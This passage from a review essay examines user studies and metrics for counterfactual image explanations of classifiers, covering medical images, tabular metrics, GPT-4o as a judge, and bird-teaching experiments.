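Experts do not always assume that the classifier's reasons are medically sound, however. The dermatologists reported irrelevant changes in the background skin, and one radiologist suspected that the chest tube had influenced the classifier. In 17 answers, Singla's residents objected to changes in density or brightness unrelated to heart size. Masking probably helped the dermatologists notice irrelevant changes, since they did not know which image the classifier considered malignant and so could not explain its decision as they went along. Asking them to record every difference, whatever its medical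 importance, also made irrelevant changes easier to notice.

Even a complaint of this kind may be weak evidence about the classifier. Singla and colleagues suggest that their classifier may have learned density as a shortcut. But residents made such complaints equally often about CycleGAN, which doesn't use the classifier while editing. CycleGAN learned from X-rays sorted by the classifier's decisions, so it may reproduce any difference between the two groups, including differences that don't affect those decisions. Heart enlargement in the edited images could have the same cause, but no resident would think to complain about it. Experts are therefore most likely to miss changes that come from the generator when those changes make medical sense.

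I would treat an expert's description of a counterfactual image as a hypothesis about the classifier and test it by computation. Singla and colleagues ran such a test for pacemakers, because a radiologist who saw their method erase one might conclude that the classifier relied on it. They took 300 X-rays with a pacemaker and a positive prediction for cardiomegaly, painted over the pacemaker and ran the classifier again. The prediction changed by only 0.03 on average.

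Žigutytė and colleagues tested the colour changes in a similar way. From each original and its edited version they made two hybrids, one with only the new staining and one with only the new tissue structure. If s is the classifier's raw score for the target class, the contribution of the staining is

½ × [s(new staining only) − s(original) + s(full edit) − s(new structure only)]

The calculation averages the effect of changing the staining before the structure and after it. For edits towards microsatellite instability, the median rise in the score was 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from staining (medians need not add up). Staining therefore mattered, though much less than structure, which the pathologists' checklist could not have shown. But "structure" here means everything except staining, so the calculation doesn't show that the classifier relies on the particular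 glands and mucin that the pathologists ticked. The method for separating staining from structure is also imperfect, as Žigutytė and colleagues acknowledge.

None of these studies measured how often clinicians think a classifier relies on a feature it does not use. To measure this, researchers could generate counterfactual images for two classifiers, one known to rely on heart size and another trained to rely on a shortcut, such as the X-ray view that Xing and colleagues used. The generator would have to change the heart in both sets of images. Radiologists would then judge whether the classifier behind each image uses heart size, without being told which classifier it is. If they said yes for 80% of the first classifier's images and 70% of the second's, their answers would depend mostly on what they already know about hearts.

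## Whether ratings match automated scores and understanding of the model

If people's ratings of counterfactual images agreed with computed scores, a program could replace many costly user studies. The ratings would also be some evidence of how well the images explain the classifier if people who saw highly rated images understood it better. The best evidence on computed scores comes from studies of tabular data, while the evidence on understanding comes mostly from image experiments published between 2019 and 2022.

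### Seven metrics and 167 raters

Liedeker and colleagues compared computed scores with people's ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026). They trained classifiers on three public datasets about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They made counterfactuals with the prototype method that Delaney and colleagues call VLK and selected 85 that had changed the classifier's decision. Each of 167 online participants rated 12, so about 24 people rated each counterfactual.

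Participants saw a table of the original and altered values, with the changes highlighted. They said whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers were so closely related that Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a single quality score. They compared the ratings with seven metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
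|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features changed |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes (L1) |
| Closeness | The average distance to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The target-class probability from the explained classifier, multiplied by that from a second classifier |
| Trust score | The distance to the nearest other class, divided by the distance to the predicted class |
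| Completeness | How much of the importance of the classifier's top five features the changed ones account for |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.307). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings (r²). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations also differed across the three datasets. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several ratings. In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity.

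The direction of these preferences is uncertain. On the rating scale, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. Its table of averages seems to use the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average (1.87), which on a reversed scale would mean that people found the explanations satisfying but hard to understand, and that is unlikely. If the correlations also use the original scale, people preferred more and larger changes for mushrooms, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The strength of the correlations would be the same either way.

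Noise in the ratings probably weakened the correlations too. The average quality scores of the 85 counterfactuals had a standard deviation of only 0.22. Suppose different people's scores for the same counterfactual have a standard deviation of 0.7. An average over 24 people then has a random error of about 0.14, which would account for roughly 40% of the variance between counterfactuals. Even a perfect metric could then reach a correlation of only about 0.75, but that is still far above 0.307, so noise can't fully explain the weak correlations.

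### Why more metrics did not help

Papers often report several metrics together, on the assumption that they capture more in combination. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics, 127 in all, with five kinds of statistical model. They measured success on counterfactuals that the model had not seen:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average rating)

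A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Linear regression averaged −1.253, so its squared error was more than twice that of guessing the average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.474. In the paper's detailed example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and scored 0.33. Performance declined with more than three or four metrics.

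Liedeker and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics don't complement one another. Another possible reason is the small number of counterfactuals. The heart disease dataset had 25, so each model learned from 20 and predicted the other five. A linear model with seven metrics estimates eight numbers from those 20 examples, and adding a metric can make its predictions worse even if the metric contains some useful information. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per dataset to reliably detect a combination of metrics that explains 15% of the variation. The study is good evidence that these metrics can't replace human raters, but it doesn't rule out a modest relationship between the metrics and the ratings.

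Ratings predict other ratings much better. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals for tabular data by 196 people, after excluding 10 others. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were how feasible the suggested change seemed and how much people trusted it to bring about the desired outcome. The other ratings alone explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. But the same person gave all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything.

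Domnich and colleagues also found that rating patterns differed with participants' machine learning experience (p = 0.030) and medical background (p = 0.016). They tested six background variables, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. These results are a reason to record participants' backgrounds, but they don't show how experts' ratings differ from other people's.

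### From tables to images

People can see and name every edit in a table with highlighted changes, but an edit to an image may be invisible or hard to describe. Counting changed features makes sense for a mushroom with a different odour and cap colour, but counting changed pixels would give the worst possible score to an imperceptible change across a whole photograph. A metric that failed on tables might therefore fail for different reasons on images.

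Some metrics might agree with ratings more closely on images than the tabular metrics did. Anyone can see a smudge on a face, whereas only someone who knows the subject will notice an impossible combination of values in a table. Computed measures of realism, and perceptual distances such as LPIPS, also respond to visible damage of this kind.

The study also didn't ask participants how close the counterfactual was to the original or which class they saw in it. Every counterfactual changed the model's decision, so the researchers could not test whether people prefer counterfactuals that do. For images, it would be more informative to compare perceptual distance with ratings of closeness, and the classifier's probability for the target class with the class that people see. A single quality score could hide good agreement in one of these comparisons.

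### A language model as the judge

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, in place of human raters. GPT-4o compared edited images with their originals and scored them from 1 to 10 on validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. When the researchers averaged the four scores, their own editing method, CECAS, beat the diffusion-based methods DiME and ACE on seven of eight datasets. Some of the differences were small, such as 8.24 for CECAS and 8.14 for ACE on one set of smiling and unsmiling faces.

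The prompts cover the same questions as a human study. Under "validity", GPT-4o judged whether the image shows the target attribute "in a visually convincing way". This is perceived class change, although many papers use "validity" to mean a change in the classifier's decision. The two can differ considerably. When high-resolution faces were edited to look older or younger, DiME changed the classifier's decision for 94.55% of images and ACE for only 63.45%, yet GPT-4o gave DiME an average score of 3.95 and ACE 5.76. DiME also altered the faces much more, with an LPIPS distance of 0.169 against 0.045 for ACE.

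The average of the four scores is hard to interpret. If GPT-4o gave an unedited photograph 1 for validity and 10 for each of the other three, the photograph would average 7.75, which is higher than CECAS's score on five of the eight datasets. An image that explains nothing could therefore score higher than most successful edits, which is the same problem as rating the barely edited siamang for realism alone.

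Qiao and colleagues describe the model's judgements as more human-like than conventional metrics, but they report no comparison with human raters. The prompts also contain mistakes. The prompt for driving scenes introduces them as "animal images", and driving scenes are the only dataset on which CECAS did not come first. It is unknown whether this mistake affected the scores.

To check a model judge, researchers could have people and the model rate the same images, including failed edits and unedited photographs. They should then compare the model's agreement with a person against the agreement between two people, as Zhang and colleagues did for LPIPS. Each question would need its own check, because a model could detect smiles reliably and still miss a change in the person's identity. Medical images would also need a separate check, with clinicians as the human raters.

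### Forecasting a pneumonia classifier

Researchers can test whether people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its output. *GANterfactual* (2022) gave this task to 118 online participants, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care. The classifier labelled chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and was 91.7% accurate. One group saw counterfactual images, a second saw LIME heatmaps, and a third saw LRP heatmaps. LIME and LRP are established methods of marking the image regions behind a decision.

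Each participant judged 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier had labelled correctly and six incorrectly. A slider blended the original into the counterfactual or the heatmap. People in a pilot study had tended to assume that the classifier reasoned as they did, so participants in the main study first gave their own diagnosis and then forecast the classifier's output. After each forecast, they learned the actual output.

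People who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier's output better than each heatmap group did, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with counterfactuals did better than about 93% of the people with heatmaps. They were also better at describing what the classifier relies on. The dataset defines pneumonia by cloudy areas in the lungs, but people who saw heatmaps often named other parts of the body, such as the abdomen or the spine.

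The forecasting task gave counterfactuals an advantage that has little to do with understanding the classifier. A successful counterfactual always moves away from the classifier's decision, so if the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier output "pneumonia", and if they become cloudier, it output "no pneumonia". Participants could learn this rule from the feedback and get nearly every answer right, because about 95% of the method's edits changed the decision when the researchers tested it. The heatmaps did not provide this clue because they marked similar areas of the lungs for both decisions.

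A fairer test would have participants study explanations for some X-rays and then predict the classifier's output for new ones without any explanation, so that anyone who had only learned to read the slider would have to guess.

This objection applies less to the written descriptions, because knowing the direction of an edit doesn't tell a person what changed. But the researchers counted "cloudiness" as correct because that is how the dataset defines the disease. They did not check that this classifier used only cloudiness. The generator may also have added cloudiness that the classifier did not need, as in the example of the retinal lesions and the texture.

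The ratings did not closely track understanding. Participants who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied than those who saw either kind of heatmap, which is consistent with their better predictions of the classifier's output. But they did not trust the classifier significantly more than the LIME heatmap group did, although they predicted its output much better. The paper suggests that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

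The researchers deliberately trained the generator to make strong edits, which left the classifier almost certain of the opposite class, so that non-experts could see the difference. They caution that experts might find such images exaggerated. Aiming for a probability just past the point where the decision changes would keep the image closer to the original, but the change might be too faint for lay participants to see. The researchers had not yet tested this approach thoroughly.

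### Finding out which features matter

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of the slider by asking which features a classifier uses. They designed two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs closer to the middle of its body than Stretchy does. In the classifier's training images, Stretchies were also more likely to be red when the legs were ambiguous, and their blocks were usually rounder. Background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

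Because a program drew the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the classifier responded. Changing the legs reversed its decision in 41.7% of cases. Changing the animal's colour did so in 7.1%, the shape of the blocks in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%. The effect of the background was essentially random in direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant.

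The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself. It was an invertible network, which can turn an image x into a list of features z and turn any such list back into an image. The classifier's score for one class is

score = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding a multiple of w to z raises the score, and running the network backwards on the new list produces the counterfactual. No separate generator is involved.

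Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. One group saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal gradually changed class. Another saw a grid of 50 unedited images, sorted by how certain the classifier was of each class. The third saw "concepts", which are sets of example images with highlighted regions. After watching tutorial videos, everyone marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The researchers analysed the answers of 192 of the 240 people who finished. The table leaves out the concepts group, which got only 32.2% right overall, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

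| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal's colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between the counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.44). The counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but led some to believe that the background mattered. The researchers had not included these comparisons of single attributes in their registered plan, though the comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

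A slight colour shift in the counterfactuals probably explains nearly all the mistakes about the background. A separate network measured how much each attribute changed, and the average was 0.662 for the legs and 0.045 for the background, a change that a measure of proximity would barely have registered. Twenty-one participants noticed the background change and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant, while only about 13 people in the group got this question wrong.

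Participants who wrongly judged the background relevant had a reason to do so. They had learned that a counterfactual shows what matters to the classifier, and the counterfactuals did change the background. Changing the background also reversed the classifier's decision almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks. Sixt and colleagues could call the shape relevant and the background irrelevant only because they had measured whether the effect was consistent, which participants could not do.

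The sorted grid is a useful comparison because it takes almost no effort to produce. The X-ray study had no group that saw one. Counterfactuals were better than two kinds of heatmap at this task, but people might have done as well with a dozen X-rays shown beside the classifier's outputs.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Other experiments used a classifier's explanations to teach people a subject. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird. The method takes photographs of two species and looks for a region in each, such that replacing the network's internal features for the first region with those for the second moves its output towards the second species. It repeats this until the decision changes, which took an average of 5.3 swaps for similar species. People then see the two real photographs with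 the regions highlighted, rather than a generated image.

Twenty-six machine learning graduate students took part in short sessions. In each, they practised on nine photographs of two species, labelled only "Alpha" and "Bravo", and then identified the species in five new photographs from memory. When they made a mistake in practice, they received one of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback after a mistake | Correct in the test |
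|---|---|
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8% |
| Heatmap from GradCAM, a standard method | 74.3% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1% |

The advantage of counterfactuals had a confidence level of 87% over plain feedback and 51% over heatmaps. Both are below the usual standard of 95%, so chance could explain both advantages. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with heatmaps needs further study.

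They also tested nine people who knew nothing about machine learning. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals. Each person completed five sessions, for a total of 225 test answers. Assuming half came from each condition, the 10.7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, even if all the answers were independent. The result suggests that people don't need to know about machine learning to benefit from counterfactuals, but nine people are too few to show whether non-experts benefit more than machine learning students.

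Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, reported a much larger effect with a faster method that combines heatmaps for two classes. Learners' accuracy rose from chance to 95%. But according to Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, that experiment used only one pair of species. A single distinctive marking could produce such a result.

Vandenhende and colleagues used 155 pairs of species and 25 online workers to study whether the highlighted regions should show the same part of the bird. The earlier method by Goyal and colleagues sometimes matched one bird's wing with another's head, because this changed the network's output most. Vandenhende and colleagues added a second term to the search that favours pairs of regions that a separate network represents similarly, so a beak is more likely to be matched with a beak.

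During the learning phase, everything outside the highlighted regions was blurred, so the workers could learn only from those regions. They then identified ten birds without help.

| Method | Randomly chosen photographs | Photographs chosen to favour matching parts |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | 77.4% | 62.8% |

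The random photographs give the fair comparison, and on those the new method was ahead by only three to four points. The paper gives no margin of error for this lead. For the right-hand column, the researchers chose photographs on which their method matched body parts better than the others did. The gap widened to about 18 points, mainly because the older methods did worse. This supports the claim that mismatched parts hinder learning, but it doesn't show how much the new method helps in ordinary use.

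People did not learn best from the method that needed the fewest edits. Preferring swaps between matching body parts raised the number of swaps needed to change the network's decision from 5.5 to 6.8, in a computed comparison that, like the teaching experiment, used one photograph of the second species at a time. People learned from only the first swap, and being able to compare one beak with another helped them. This fits Delaney's finding that people edit images by meaningful parts. In this case, a higher computed score, the share of swaps that match the same body part, also went with a better result for people.

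### Learning the subject or learning the model

Someone can learn to tell two birds apart without learning how the classifier does it. If a network recognises a species of duck by the water around it, a faithful explanation would highlight the water. A learner who relied on the water would do badly with a duck on land. An explanation that highlighted the beak would teach the learner more about ducks but would be wrong about the network.

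To separate the two kinds of learning, one can ask how well a person would do if they knew the subject perfectly but had no idea how the classifier worked.

| Experiment | What counts as correct | Score from knowing only the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bird teaching | The real species | 100% |
| Imaginary animals | Which attributes the classifier uses | 60% |
| Pneumonia forecasts | The classifier's output | 50% |

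An ornithologist would classify every bird correctly without any explanation. In the experiment with imaginary animals, a person who knew only that the legs define the two species would call the legs relevant and everything else irrelevant, which is correct for three of the five attributes. In the pneumonia task, a perfect radiologist who assumed that the classifier was always right would get six of the 12 forecasts wrong, because the researchers included six cases that the classifier got wrong.

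The bird experiments therefore did not directly test whether people understood the network. The same researchers could have tested this by asking learners which species the network would output for photographs it misclassifies. The pneumonia study used such cases, but the direction of the edit revealed the answer. Of the three designs, the one with imaginary animals tested understanding most clearly, and its counterfactuals did not significantly outperform a grid of ordinary images.

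The distinction also affects the choice of participants. Experts already know the subject, so researchers would learn little about how counterfactuals affect them from a bird-teaching task. Their knowledge could even lower their score in a forecasting task if they gave the right diagnosis instead of the classifier's. Lay participants start without that knowledge, so their forecasts could improve because they learned about pneumonia, the classifier, or both.

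### What newer generators change

None of these experiments used a diffusion model. In 2020, Wang and Vasconcelos argued that realistic images of specialised subjects were too difficult to synthesise, and the bird studies showed pairs of real photographs instead. In 2025, Qiao and colleagues used a diffusion model to edit photographs of cougars into cheetahs and of reddish-brown horses into zebras. The edits changed the classifier's decision for 100% of the cougar images and 93% of the horse images. A new bird-teaching experiment could show the same bird with a different beak, so that learners would not have to compare two birds in different poses.

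Newer methods can also limit off-target changes like the shifting background that misled people in 2022. CECAS first makes a rough edit to find which parts of the picture need to change, and later restores the other parts from the original. In the researchers' examples, the older method ACE put dark patches on some women's chins when making them look older, because the older men in the training data often had beards, but CECAS did not. CECAS still made some unwanted changes, and on high-resolution faces edited for age, DiME did better on a computed measure of changes to other attributes.

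CECAS also discourages changes to confounding features. It looks for the edited image x′ that minimises

L(x′, target class) + α · L_S

The first term rewards a change of decision, as in the other search formulas. L_S, which is weighted by α, grows as the confounding features move away from their original values. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer images changed the classifier's decision as α increased. They infer that many successful edits at low values of α relied on shortcuts.

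If so, the classifier was using those shortcuts, and a high α hides them from viewers. People would probably rate such images as closer to the originals and more convincing. They might also learn more about what makes a face look old, but they would be less likely to discover that the classifier relied on the shortcuts.
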